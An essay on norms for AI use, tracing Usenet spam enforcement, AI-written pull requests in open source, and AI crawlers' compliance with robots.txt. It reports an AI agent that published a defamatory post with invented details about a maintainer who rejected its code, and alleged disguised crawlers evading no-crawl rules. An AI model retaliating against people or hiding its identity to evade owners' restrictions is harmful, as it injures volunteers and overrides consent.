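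In surveys, people agree most clearly on what institutions should disclose. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that in August 2026, 76% of Americans thought employers should tell workers and job applicants when AI evaluates them, and 77% thought schools should tell students. Fewer than 6% disagreed.

People agree much less about their own use of AI. Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI models, surveyed 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe, the United Kingdom and Latin America. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* (2026) reports that 46% would publish AI-generated work without disclosing it, while 54% thought others should disclose it. The article treats this as a contradiction, but the public may be split rather than inconsistent. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the people who would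 hide their use may be the same people who see no need for anyone to disclose it.

People who do disclose their use of AI may be judged more harshly for it. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which office workers rated identical pieces of writing. When they knew that AI had helped, they judged the writer to be significantly lazier, less principled and less worthy of recommendation.

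A norm of disclosing AI use is hard to establish when the people who follow it are penalized. Readers have also become suspicious, but they can't easily tell when someone is hiding AI use. HRreview's *Fake news?* reports a survey of 2,000 British and American adults, conducted for an email software company, in which 41% had doubted whether a message was authentic. The penalty for disclosure might shrink if nearly everyone disclosed, but the first people to disclose face it while their colleagues keep quiet.

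Americans are divided over using AI even for an ordinary email. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 Americans, 20% of those asked had used AI to write an email to someone, 23% would consider it and 52% would not. YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30* (2026) found that 21% of Americans under 30 had submitted AI-produced work as their own, compared with 11% of Americans overall.

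### Unchecked work, note-takers and agents in the chat

A rule against sending colleagues unchecked AI output has a precedent in RFC 1855. It noted that the sender and the recipient of an email each paid about half the cost of delivering it, and gave this as a basic reason why people disliked unsolicited advertising. AI shifts more of the work from a document's writer to its reader. An employee can produce a ten-page report in a minute, but a colleague may still need half an hour to read it and longer to find the mistakes.

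Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* (2026), a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, and substantially reworked 5%. Some workers may have checked an output carefully and found nothing to change. The figures describe what workers do, not how much checking their colleagues expect.

*Workplace AI Etiquette* (Song, 2026) collects advice from etiquette coaches and a social psychologist. They recommend asking the others in a meeting before an AI note-taker joins, and leaving it out of sensitive discussions, because people share fewer ideas when software is transcribing every remark. They also advise against using AI to write apologies or condolences. This is expert opinion, so it doesn't show how many people agree. The rule about note-takers probably has the best chance of lasting, because a note-taker is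 often visible in the list of participants and some states, including California, already require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.

Group chats have no settled custom for AI agents yet. Friends planning a trip may happily give their details to somebody's human assistant, but if an AI agent joins the chat, they are likely to ask who stores the conversation and who else can read it. A user can avoid those questions by having the agent write under the user's own name, so the people who are open about using an agent face the objections, as with AI text at work. A rule that users must announce their agents would let the others decide what to share, and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is already a step toward such a rule.

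RFC 1855 set an early rule for automation in chats by telling users not to let their software greet people automatically. Hambridge wrote it for people, but an agent could follow it too. An agent could also read a group's entire FAQ in seconds before posting. AOL's subscribers often could not find the FAQ, but an agent probably can, as long as its developer or user has told it to look.

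## Volunteer enforcement against spam and machine-made contributions

In April 1994, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, a married couple with a law practice in Arizona, flooded Usenet with an advertisement. They wanted clients for the green card lottery, through which the US government hands out some permanent residence permits. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, they hired a programmer to write a script that posted the advertisement to 5,500 newsgroups. Usenet allowed a user to "cross-post" one message to several groups, and most reading software would then show it to each person only once. The script posted a separate copy to every group, so people saw the advertisement repeatedly.

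Complaints arrived within minutes and soon numbered in the thousands. A user in Australia sent 1,000 fake requests for information every day, and a 16-year-old threatened to burn down the firm's office. The computer that delivered the couple's email crashed repeatedly, and after three days their provider, Internet Direct of Phoenix, closed the account. Netcom, another provider, also dropped Canter, citing Usenet's codes of behaviour and his public plans to advertise again. The lawyers claimed to have earned over $100,000. They set up a company to post advertisements for other people and signed a contract for a book on making a fortune online. Tennessee later disbarred Canter over the advertising, but he had already stopped practising law.

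In the condition *p* × *s* > *g*, *p* was close to 1 because nobody could miss the advertisement, but the sanction, *s*, was weak. Canter and Siegel wanted only clients from the newsgroups, so unlike the ranchers of Shasta County, they did not need their neighbours' goodwill. Even if they had spent a minute deleting each of 10,000 angry messages, $100,000 would still have paid them $600 an hour. Losing an account hurt them more than any insult, but only until another provider sold them a new one.

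### Cancelling the copies

Arnt Gulbrandsen, a programmer, targeted the messages instead of the senders and quickly wrote a tool to cancel them. Usenet let people withdraw their own messages by sending a second message, and such "cancelbots" sent that second message while pretending to be the original sender (Lemley, 1998, *The Law and Economics of Internet Norms*).

Since this was a forgery, the people who did it needed a rule that others would accept. The usual one was the Breidbart Index, named after the Usenet user Seth Breidbart. For each copy of a message, take the square root of the number of newsgroups it went to, then add up the results:

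BI = √*n*₁ + √*n*₂ + √*n*₃ + …

Cancellers generally treated a message as spam if its index reached 20 within 45 days. A single message cross-posted to nine groups scored only 3, while twenty separate copies, each posted to one group, scored 20. The green card advertisement would have scored 5,500. The index did not depend on content, so cancellers treated advertisements and sermons alike, and anyone who doubted a cancellation could check it by counting the copies.

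Lemley writes that cancellers had no agreed set of rules. That gives the index too little credit, but he is right that nobody had to use it. The Church of Scientology used the same forged withdrawals as the spam fighters to cancel posts it disagreed with in the newsgroup alt.religion.scientology.

Cancelling also used a lot of capacity. In August 1997 an administrator reported that 40% of the million messages his system had processed that Friday were spam, 40% were cancellations and 20% were legitimate. In 1998 one group of spam fighters called a moratorium on cancelling, hoping to push people towards other solutions.

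### Cutting off whole providers

A provider could stop a spammer by closing one account, but it had little reason to while the spam burdened other people's servers. The "Usenet Death Penalty" put pressure on such providers to act. In the passive form, administrators agreed to stop relaying any messages from the provider. In the active form, a cancelbot deleted all the provider's messages. A partial penalty covered only some newsgroups.

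On Friday 1 August 1997, a loose coalition of administrators began an active penalty against UUNET, a major internet provider. CNN's *Spamming leads to UUNET 'death penalty'* (1997) reported the administrators' claims that UUNET had answered complaints with excuses and that about half of all spam cancellations concerned messages from its dial-up accounts. A British administrator had sent UUNET some 50 complaints in a week and received only form letters. Bell Atlantic, which had received a similar warning a few weeks earlier, had avoided a penalty by acting at once. A UUNET executive called the penalty "digital terrorism". The coalition lifted the penalty within about a week, after UUNET began to deal with the spam.

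Email needed a different method, because a cancelbot could not withdraw a message from a mailbox. Paul Vixie's Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS) published the Realtime Blackhole List of providers that its managers believed helped spammers. *What Larry Doesn't Get* (Post, 2000) explains that a provider could be listed for hosting web pages that spam advertised, for example, or for running an "open relay", a mail server that let strangers send messages through it and so hide where they came from. Other providers could subscribe and set their own servers to delete all mail to or from the listed addresses. By the end of 1998, about a quarter of internet domains subscribed, and the list had at various times included America Online, Microsoft and Netcom.

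### Lemley's objections and Post's defence

Lemley, a law professor, was responding to scholars who wanted courts to defer to the internet's own norms, or even to let those norms replace law. He called his article a polemic and did not weigh the faults he found against those of public law. Some of his five objections have held up better than others.

He argued that norms form most easily in small groups with stable membership, but the internet had grown from under a million scientists to over 100 million people of every kind. Its early norm against commercial activity already looked quaint. He was right about commerce in general, but he also suspected that a newer norm of tolerating unsolicited advertising had emerged. That norm never really took hold. Providers kept blocking spam, and Congress passed a law on it in 2003.

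Lemley also doubted that such a mixed population shared any norms. Most users had never thought about cancelbots. Offline, about two-thirds of software licensing lawyers believed that the licence inside a box of software bound the buyer, while Lemley thought most buyers believed they had simply bought the program. Such disagreement is a good reason for a judge to be wary of "custom", but it was less of an obstacle to enforcement, which needed only the server administrators. They dealt with each other constantly and were much closer to Ellickson's close-knit group than Usenet's readers were.

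The objection about harm to outsiders is stronger. Lemley compared a norm that harms people who have no say in it to a norm among bank robbers that permits theft. UUNET's customers lost their messages whether or not they had ever sent spam, and this was deliberate. The coalition's spokesman said the aim was to "mobilize the user base" so that customers would pressure UUNET.

Lemley also pointed out that a network is worth more to everyone when more people are on it, so cutting off a provider hurts both sides. But the threat alone was often enough. Bell Atlantic gave in before any penalty began, and Netcom changed its policies in 1998 after being threatened with one. Because exclusion was so harmful, providers took the threat seriously, which kept actual exclusions rare and short.

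Finally, Lemley asked who had the right to enforce these norms. Netcom could only try to persuade a group calling itself the SubGenius Police Usenet Tactical Unit Mobile to change its mind. He preferred judges, though without much enthusiasm. The record supports him on this point, since the Church of Scientology used the spam fighters' method against its critics without needing anyone's permission.

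Lessig had called the people behind the blacklist "vigilantes", and Post replied that one could just as easily call them activists. Post preferred letting people choose among many competing plans to making a single collective decision, and each provider did choose whether to subscribe to the list. This was a good argument for email, because a list that blocked too much would annoy its subscribers' customers, and providers could switch to rivals such as Spamhaus. The argument is much weaker for an active death penalty, which deleted messages on every server that had not opted out of cancellations. It also does little to justify blocking a blacklisted provider's innocent customers, who chose neither the list nor the spammer.

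### Rules for AI-written code

Open-source programmers now have a similar problem. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code. On GitHub, the largest site that hosts it, outsiders can by default propose a change, known as a pull request. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, decide which changes to accept. AI agents have made pull requests very easy to write, but people still have to review them. Lamb (2026), in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, describes contributors who sent more than ten in a day. When Lamb commented on the code, replies that looked like unedited AI output often came back within minutes.

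In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) suspects that many of these contributors don't use the software at all and want an impressive GitHub profile to show recruiters. If so, they are much like Canter and Siegel, because their reward comes from outside the group and its disapproval does them little harm.

Machine-made contributions are harder to catch than spam. A cancelbot could detect spam by counting copies of a message, but an agent can write forty different pull requests, so someone has to read each one to judge its quality. The bad ones are usually called "slop". *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number maintainers flagged rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, mostly without giving a reason. The reasons they did give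 ranged from code that failed to build to "looks AI to me".

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched GitHub's 2,000 most popular projects, added 36 other well-known projects and organisations, and found 281 written policies on AI contributions. Most such policies are probably very recent, since 84 of the 92 files they tracked that deal only with AI date from 2026. About 83% of the 281 policies permit or encourage AI-written code and 15% forbid it. Two-thirds require a lot of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. Projects are stricter about conversation, where 28% forbid AI and 14% allow it. The policies contain 188 measures against slop:

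| Measure | Times found | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Close the pull request with little or no review | 91 | Apache Flink does this to text that looks AI-written and unedited |
| Ban or block the user | 39 | Oxc bans people who repeatedly send slop |
| Refuse autonomous agents | 26 | Zed accepts nothing from them |
| Restrict newcomers or outsiders | 9 | Mypy closes newcomers' pull requests if AI wrote most of the code |
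| Require approval first | 6 | Docusaurus wants significant changes agreed in advance |
| Give instructions to agents | 4 | llama.cpp tells agents to remove it from their list of targets |
| Label the pull request | 4 | Vitest adds "maybe automated" and closes it after three days unless a person responds |
| Limit the number | 3 | Kilo Code allows three open at once |
| Stop accepting pull requests | 3 | PocketBase has temporarily closed them to outsiders |
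| Denounce the user | 3 | Ghostty keeps a public list |

Closing pull requests on sight lets a maintainer get through many more of them in a day, which matters because sanctions stop deterring people once there are more breaches than reviewers can handle. But it also leads to more mistakes, and a newcomer whose honest work is rejected without explanation may not come back.

Almost half the policies require contributors to disclose AI use, but the rules differ on how. RustPython wants a line beginning "Assisted-by" in each commit message (the note attached to a saved change), and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that some coding agents add. The Requests project tells contributors to delete any such AI credit, so following one project's rule can mean accidentally breaking another's. In Vanderose's sample, only 14% of the people who sent slop had disclosed using AI. That figure doesn't measure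 compliance, because some of those projects may have had no disclosure rule and the sample excludes people who sent good work. But contributors, like office workers, have a reason to keep quiet about using AI if they expect disclosure to count against them.

Some projects that once accepted AI contributions under certain conditions now ban them. Hora and colleagues recorded that Meilisearch, a search engine, asked contributors to disclose AI use. By 11 November 2026, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed Meilisearch among 22 projects that ban AI contributions. A ban is simpler to state than a disclosure rule, but compliance is no easier to check.

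### Lists of people and closed doors

The Ghostty project, which develops a terminal program, invites other projects to use its public list of bad contributors. This resembles the Realtime Blackhole List, and Post's defence of that list also applies here, since each project decides whether to consult Ghostty's list. The objection applies too, because if one maintainer lists a contributor by mistake, other projects could reject that person without ever looking at the evidence.

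Instead of listing the people it blocks, a project can list the people it accepts. In February 2026, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project accept contributions only from people approved by someone it trusts, and lets projects share these approvals. A blocked person then gains very little by returning under another name, because the new account would need approval too. But approval helps only if the approved person is trustworthy. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that limits on entry reduce volume without solving the problem of trust. In two serious attacks, the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm, the malicious releases came from developer accounts that were already trusted.

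GitHub has made it easier for maintainers to keep strangers out. In February 2026 it began letting them turn off pull requests entirely or restrict them to approved collaborators (GitHub, *New repository settings for configuring pull request access*, 2026). By June it was also promoting limits on pull requests, which Moraes and Wolf (2026) present as a way to manage volume in *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. Maintainers can use such settings without first agreeing with anyone about manners or arguing with the people they keep out.

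In *PRs NOT Welcome*, MacManus (2026) reports that some projects, including tldraw and Flue, now refuse all outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes. These maintainers accept AI-written code, but they would rather instruct the agents themselves than review code produced from a stranger's instructions.

Much of the harm falls on newcomers. Lamb used to give them priority, partly because projects needed more programmers and partly to help people learn, but now plans to concentrate on people who use the software. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that when the Reddit forum r/opensource barred AI projects in October, its new rules also kept out solo maintainers and people who do not write in English. This is the kind of harm to outsiders that Lemley described, because established contributors write the rules and people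 who might have become good contributors have no say in them.

### curl and the bug bounty

The developers of curl, a data-transfer tool in billions of phones, cars and televisions, tried several sanctions in turn against fake security reports. By 2025, their bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws, was attracting many invented reports written with AI. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, added a form that asked people whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four submissions, and then people stopped admitting it. Stenberg banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat, but not well enough.

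Curl had failed to raise *p* or *s* far enough, so on 1 February 2026 it removed most of *g* by ending the bounty. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written that April, Stenberg says slop was no longer a problem. Between 15% and 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. Ending the payments probably helped, but AI tools were also getting much better at finding flaws, and one project's experience is not enough to separate the two causes.

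The good reports then became a problem too. In a later post, *ignore the slop*, Stenberg describes receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. The hundreds he had received in recent months had all involved AI. He was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had become worried about his hours.

Norms against spam don't help with accurate reports. A canceller could delete the green card advertisement without hurting the newsgroups, but if Stenberg ignores an accurate report about curl, a flaw stays in software on billions of devices. He still asks people to write a short summary themselves and calls it rude to send a wall of AI-generated text. Short summaries would make reports quicker to read, but he would still have to check each flaw, write the fix and publish a warning. He wants companies that rely on curl to pay for more developers but does not expect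 many to.

### When the rule-breaker hits back

Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, requires any new code to have a human who can show that they understand it. In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement. Willison (2026) notes that the agent was responding to a task marked "Good first issue", a label projects use for work suited to newcomers. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal.

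The agent then published a blog post about him. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that it had searched through his past contributions and personal information, and that it accused him of insecurity and prejudice, partly based on invented details. It later posted an apology and kept sending code to other projects. Shambaugh thought probably nobody had told it to attack him, though he did not then know who was running it. Its operator later came forward.

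The attack did not get the code accepted, and Shambaugh called it ineffectual. But it added to the burden that, as Major pointed out, falls on whoever punishes a breach. The agent attacked Shambaugh publicly by name, which took its operator almost no effort. A few such cases could persuade other volunteers to leave bad code requests unanswered instead of refusing them.

Administrators in 1997 could pressure UUNET because its spammers needed UUNET accounts. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers, so no company could switch the agent off. GitHub could close the agent's account, and was probably the closest thing to a provider that people could have complained to. Shambaugh wrote his reply on GitHub mostly for future agents that might read the page, hoping to teach them how to behave.

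### Wikipedia and arXiv

Wikipedia's volunteers have tried to find signs of AI text that are as easy to check as a count of copies. In August 2025, the English edition began letting administrators delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that a language model had written it and nobody had reviewed it. These signs include phrases addressed to the chatbot's user, such as an offer to revise the draft, and references to books or papers that do not exist. Like the Breidbart Index, they let enforcers act without judging an article's merits. But better models leave fewer of these signs, while the index will always work on mass copying. That November, the editors also adopted a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch, which is much harder to enforce when the text looks normal.

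The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, already required many new submitters to get an endorsement from an established author. On 1 October 2026 it also limited each submitter to two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap and said that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In October, the cap's first month, they rose to 42,152, a record at the time, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

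That is an increase of 4.4%, but only about 1% in submissions per day, because October is a day longer. Doubling in two years means growing about 3% a month, so growth may have slowed a little, but one month is far too short to tell. The cap affects only people who would otherwise have submitted three or more papers in a month, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns as the submitter. It doesn't stop scientists from each using AI to write one extra paper.

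## The robots.txt file and other requests that machines can read

Reviewers and moderators find a breach only after it happens, but website owners can state their wishes beforehand in a short text file called robots.txt. The file is mainly for crawlers, programs that automatically visit web pages to copy or index them. It does not block anything, and a crawler's operator can ignore it without immediate consequences, but the big search engines have mostly obeyed it for three decades. AI companies have made this convention harder to sustain, partly because they want pages for purposes that many owners dislike, and partly because some argue that the file does not cover visits that a person requested.

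### How the file works

Suppose the owner of a recipe site publishes this file at the site's top level:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Crawl-delay: 10
Disallow: /drafts/
```

In the first two lines, the site's owner asks GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect training material for its models, to stay off the whole site. The asterisk stands for every crawler the owner has not named. In the last three lines, the owner asks those crawlers to wait ten seconds between pages and not to fetch the drafts.

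A crawler that complies first downloads robots.txt and looks for a group of lines under its own name. If it finds none, it uses the group under the asterisk. It then checks each address it wants against the rules in that group. If two rules conflict, the longer, more specific one applies. A named group replaces the general one, so if the owner gave Google's crawler its own group with the single line "Allow: /", Google could copy the drafts as well.

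The crawl delay is an unofficial extension to robots.txt that some crawlers ignore. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, found that nearly half of the sites that set a delay choose ten seconds. At that pace, loading ten thousand pages from a small site would take almost 28 hours instead of a night.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) made the file's format an official standard in 2022, as RFC 9309. But the standard settles only how to write and read the file. The IETF's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* asks crawlers to honour the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". (Courts and EU officials have since had to consider what legal weight the file carries.) Unlike a password, robots.txt can't keep out a dishonest operator's crawler. Anyone can also read the file, so an owner who lists a secret folder in it reveals the folder's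 location.

### Why search engines obeyed

Martijn Koster created the protocol after crawlers overwhelmed his website (Google, *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification*, 2019). He proposed it to a mailing list in 1993 and revised it after discussion with other people who worked on crawlers, then usually called robots. On 3 July 1994, he announced in *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (Koster, 1994) that the developers of most robots in operation either used it already or had promised to support it soon.

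The robots.txt file was a response to practical complaints. *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* describes robots that swamped servers with rapid requests or fetched the same files repeatedly. Others crawled endless trees of automatically generated pages, or triggered scripts with side effects, "such as voting".

Nobody could punish a robot's author for ignoring the file, but the author had little to gain by doing so. Duplicate pages, temporary files and endless trees of links are useless in a search index, so *g*, the gain from breaking the rule, was close to zero and even a weak sanction was enough. For pages like these, robots.txt was almost a convention, since it saved work for both the crawler's operator and the site. Search engines also depended on site owners' goodwill, and owners mostly wanted to appear in search results because those brought visitors. A small group of people wrote nearly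 all the robots, and many of them read the same mailing list.

AI companies often send few visitors back. TollBit, a company that monitors bots for publishers, found that European publishers received one human visit from an AI app for every 179 visits by AI bots in the first half of 2026, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. A company training a model also wants the pages that owners most want to protect, such as articles and pictures, so obeying the file now means giving up material it wants.

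Site owners responded by writing more rules. Calvano (2025) found in *AI Bots and Robots.txt* that almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot by August 2025. Some sites later removed their restrictions, and Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* that licensing deals with AI companies were a likely reason. If so, those owners had been using the file partly to bargain, which nobody needed to do when the dispute was over server load.

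Site owners who block crawlers can also lose human visitors. PPC Land (2026) reports a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The researchers saw the decline in data on people's browsing, so it wasn't only a drop in bot visits.

### How well crawlers comply

In a 2025 study, researchers at Duke University tested whether bots comply with robots.txt. They collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites over 40 days and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. They tried three increasingly strict versions of the file, ranging from a request to slow down to a request to stay away. Bots complied less as the files became stricter. Some types, including the crawlers behind AI search engines, rarely checked the file at all.

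The first result is what the condition *p* × *s* > *g* predicts. The chance of getting caught and the penalty were the same under all three files, but a bot that obeyed the strictest one had to give up every page. Some of the difference may instead come from accidental compliance, because a bot that was slow anyway satisfies a request for delay without having read it, while a bot that visits can't satisfy a request to stay away by accident.

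Liu and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, San Diego, reached a result more favourable to the large companies. They set up their own sites, disallowed AI crawlers and watched which ones visited. Of the 24 AI-related names on their list, eight belonged to bots that visited and could be tested. The other 16 went untested, three of them because no crawler uses those names. Seven of the eight bots complied, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and Meta. The exception was Bytespider, run by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The two studies are compatible, because a few well-known companies can comply while many smaller operators do not.

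The same researchers surveyed 203 professional artists, who perhaps have the most to lose from AI training, and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it was, but most did not trust AI companies to respect it. Even artists who know about the file cannot edit it if their portfolio sits on a commercial hosting service that doesn't allow it. The researchers examined more than 1,100 artists' sites to see how much control such services gave. Koster's norm arose among people who ran their own servers and knew one another's software, a group that never included illustrators with hosted portfolios.

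Impersonation is a problem for all such studies. A bot identifies itself in its user-agent string, a line of text sent with each request, but its operator can put anything there. A scraper that calls itself Googlebot may get into sites that welcome Google, and the studies then attribute its misconduct to Google. A bot that poses as an ordinary browser isn't counted at all. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish the network addresses their bots use, so a site owner can check whether a visitor that claims to be GPTBot really comes from OpenAI. These lists don't help trace a visitor that doesn't claim to be a particular company's bot.

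Disguising a bot lowers *p* in the condition for a stable norm. If a bot identifies itself and ignores robots.txt, the site's owner can find its name in the logs and complain, block it or tell a journalist. Compliance rates measured among "self-declared" bots therefore reflect operators who still care somewhat about their reputation, and the rate across all bots is probably lower.

### When a person asked for the page

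A user-triggered fetcher is a program that loads a web page because a person has just asked an AI assistant something. Companies publicly disagree about whether robots.txt applies to these programs.

OpenAI's documentation lists GPTBot, which collects training data, and OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search results. Site owners can control each through robots.txt. A third bot, ChatGPT-User, visits pages during a conversation, and OpenAI warns that because a user started the action, "robots.txt rules may not apply". ChatGPT-User obeyed the file in earlier tests by Liu and colleagues and, in August 2025, by Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 OpenAI removed the wording that had put ChatGPT-User under robots.txt.

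Google has a similar policy. It lists fetchers that "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the page, and in March 2026 it added Google-Agent, which its AI agents use to browse and act on websites. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also says its fetcher generally ignores the file, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

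Anthropic says that its three bots all honour robots.txt, including Claude-User, which fetches pages in response to users' questions. If a site's owner disallows Claude-User, Claude can't retrieve the site's pages for users who ask about them. Anthropic also hosts browsers that Claude uses to carry out tasks. These browsers use the name Claude-Agent, and Anthropic has a separate policy page for them.

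The companies that claim an exemption have a reasonable argument from history. Koster defined robots as programs that move through many pages by following links, and a fetcher that loads one page for one person doesn't do that. Web browsers also load pages on request, and nobody expects them to check robots.txt first. Google's exemption covers several unobjectionable tools, such as one that reads web pages aloud. If robots.txt applied to that tool, a site could accidentally shut out people who have difficulty reading a screen.

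Perplexity also says that its assistant does not stockpile pages. It says its agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" (quoted by Contrary Research) and use the content immediately to answer. On this view, the fetcher is the reader's tool, and an owner who publishes a page for everyone has no more say over the fetcher than over the reader's choice of browser.

The comparison with a browser is weaker than it looks, because a person who types an address into a browser has chosen that page, whereas when someone asks ChatGPT which blender to buy, the assistant picks the pages. It may open a dozen, from sites the person has never heard of and will never see. Google's list includes both kinds of request. Its NotebookLM fetcher loads individual pages whose addresses users have supplied, while Google-Agent navigates the web on its own.

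An agent can also cause the problems that led Koster to write the protocol. In 1994 robots cast votes by accidentally triggering scripts, and an agent today can fill in a form or put goods in a shopping basket. The load on a server depends on the number of requests, not the reason for them. If 5,000 people ask an assistant about a small site in one day, the site may have to serve 5,000 pages without anyone seeing an advertisement.

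A general rule under the asterisk may well date from before AI assistants, and its author may never have thought about them. But an owner who writes "User-agent: ChatGPT-User" and "Disallow: /" has considered this specific fetcher and refused it. OpenAI can still argue that the user's wishes should come first, but not plausibly that the owner meant something else.

The disagreement is over whether an agent should put its user's request for a page ahead of the owner's request that the agent stay away. The exemption seems fair when the user named the page, much less fair when the assistant chose it, and least fair when the owner has refused that fetcher by name. None of the four companies makes these distinctions. Doing so would be only slightly harder than applying a single rule to each bot, since the assistant's software can detect whether the user supplied the address.

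The question is becoming more pressing because agent traffic is growing fastest. Traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, compared with 597% for scrapers, according to a report by the cybersecurity firm HUMAN Security (cited in Fortune, 2026). Growth that steep usually starts from a tiny base, and training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. But bots of all kinds accounted for 57.5% of web page requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026. In March, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had not expected them to pass half until the end of 2027.

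Anthropic's position puts it at a disadvantage, because some users will prefer ChatGPT if it can open a page that Claude cannot. Bicchieri's account of norms suggests that a company in this position follows the rule only as long as it believes enough others do, and two of Anthropic's largest competitors have now stated in writing that they don't. Site owners can reward restraint by allowing Claude-User while blocking its competitors' equivalents, but so far many don't distinguish between them.

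When a website blocks a company's bots, the company may disguise them, as Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of doing. For *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare set up new websites, which no search engine had indexed, and disallowed all bots. Perplexity still answered questions about the sites' content. The team concluded that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, the company switched to a disguised one. According to PC Gamer, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that "Modern AI assistants work fundamentally differently from traditional web crawling".

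Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the second half of Perplexity's reply does not address the charge. A company may sincerely believe that robots.txt does not bind its assistant, but that does not justify hiding the assistant's name. OpenAI and Google claim the exemption and still identify their fetchers, so site owners can at least block them by other means.

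### What TollBit counted

TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, provides the most widely cited recent figures on fetchers. Search Engine Journal reports that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that European sites had disallowed. The fetchers ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had listed them by name.

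TollBit counts every request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised. This is a fair measure of how often bots go against site owners' requests, but it treats a fetcher whose maker openly claims an exemption the same as one whose maker promised to obey, so it measures dishonesty poorly. TollBit also sells publishers a paywall for bots and a way to license their content, and both are easier to sell to a publisher who no longer trusts robots.txt.

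The ranking of the bots also needs care because, as PPC Land points out, a fetcher that few sites disallow has few chances to disobey. Only 9% of European sites disallow Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, and for Perplexity-User the figures are 13% and 26%. The "nearly half" figure also doesn't mean that ChatGPT-User obeyed the rest. A fetcher reaches a page only if somebody's question leads there, and for some sites there may have been no such question.

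TollBit found that the median European site had its instructions ignored nearly three times as often as the median North American one. The gap may be due more to which publishers use TollBit than to a difference between the continents. Digiday notes that only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in the analysis were European, and that neither Cloudflare nor the bot-blocking company DataDome saw the same consistent gap in its own data.

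In the second quarter of 2025, TollBit put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26%. That figure covered AI bots in general, while the newer figure of 15% covers page fetchers on European sites, so we can't reliably tell from the two whether compliance is getting worse. The change in OpenAI's documentation is better evidence that the norm has weakened, because OpenAI once accepted the rule for its fetcher and no longer does.

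### Stating what a page may be used for

A crawler that obeys robots.txt perfectly may still not do what the site's owner wants. The file covers which pages a crawler loads, but many owners care more about what happens to the pages afterwards. The recipe site's owner may be glad to appear in search results but not want the recipes in a training set.

Companies have partly solved this by giving each purpose its own name, as OpenAI does with GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. Google lets site owners refuse some AI uses by writing rules for "Google-Extended", a name that no crawler uses. But owners have to write separate rules for each company. TollBit tracks bots from 40 scraping vendors, and an owner who wants to refuse them all has to learn their names and keep up with new ones. Until the owner has heard of a bot and added a rule for it, the bot is free to visit the site.

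An IETF working group called aipref, short for AI preferences, is developing a common vocabulary so that a website owner can state a preference once for everybody. On 30 October 2026, before the group had produced a final standard, Anthropic began using a signal based on one of its drafts. An owner can now say "no AI training" in a general setting, and Anthropic will apply it to training even if the owner has never heard of ClaudeBot, its training crawler. Anthropic is introducing this gradually across its services and warns that the details may change as the drafts change.

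A specific rule still overrides the general one. If an owner allowed ClaudeBot by name in 2024 and adds a general "no AI training" signal today, Anthropic follows the older line and may train on the site. Robots.txt has always worked this way, but an owner who forgets the old line will get the opposite of what they intended. The signal also covers only training, so it does not settle the argument over user-triggered fetchers.

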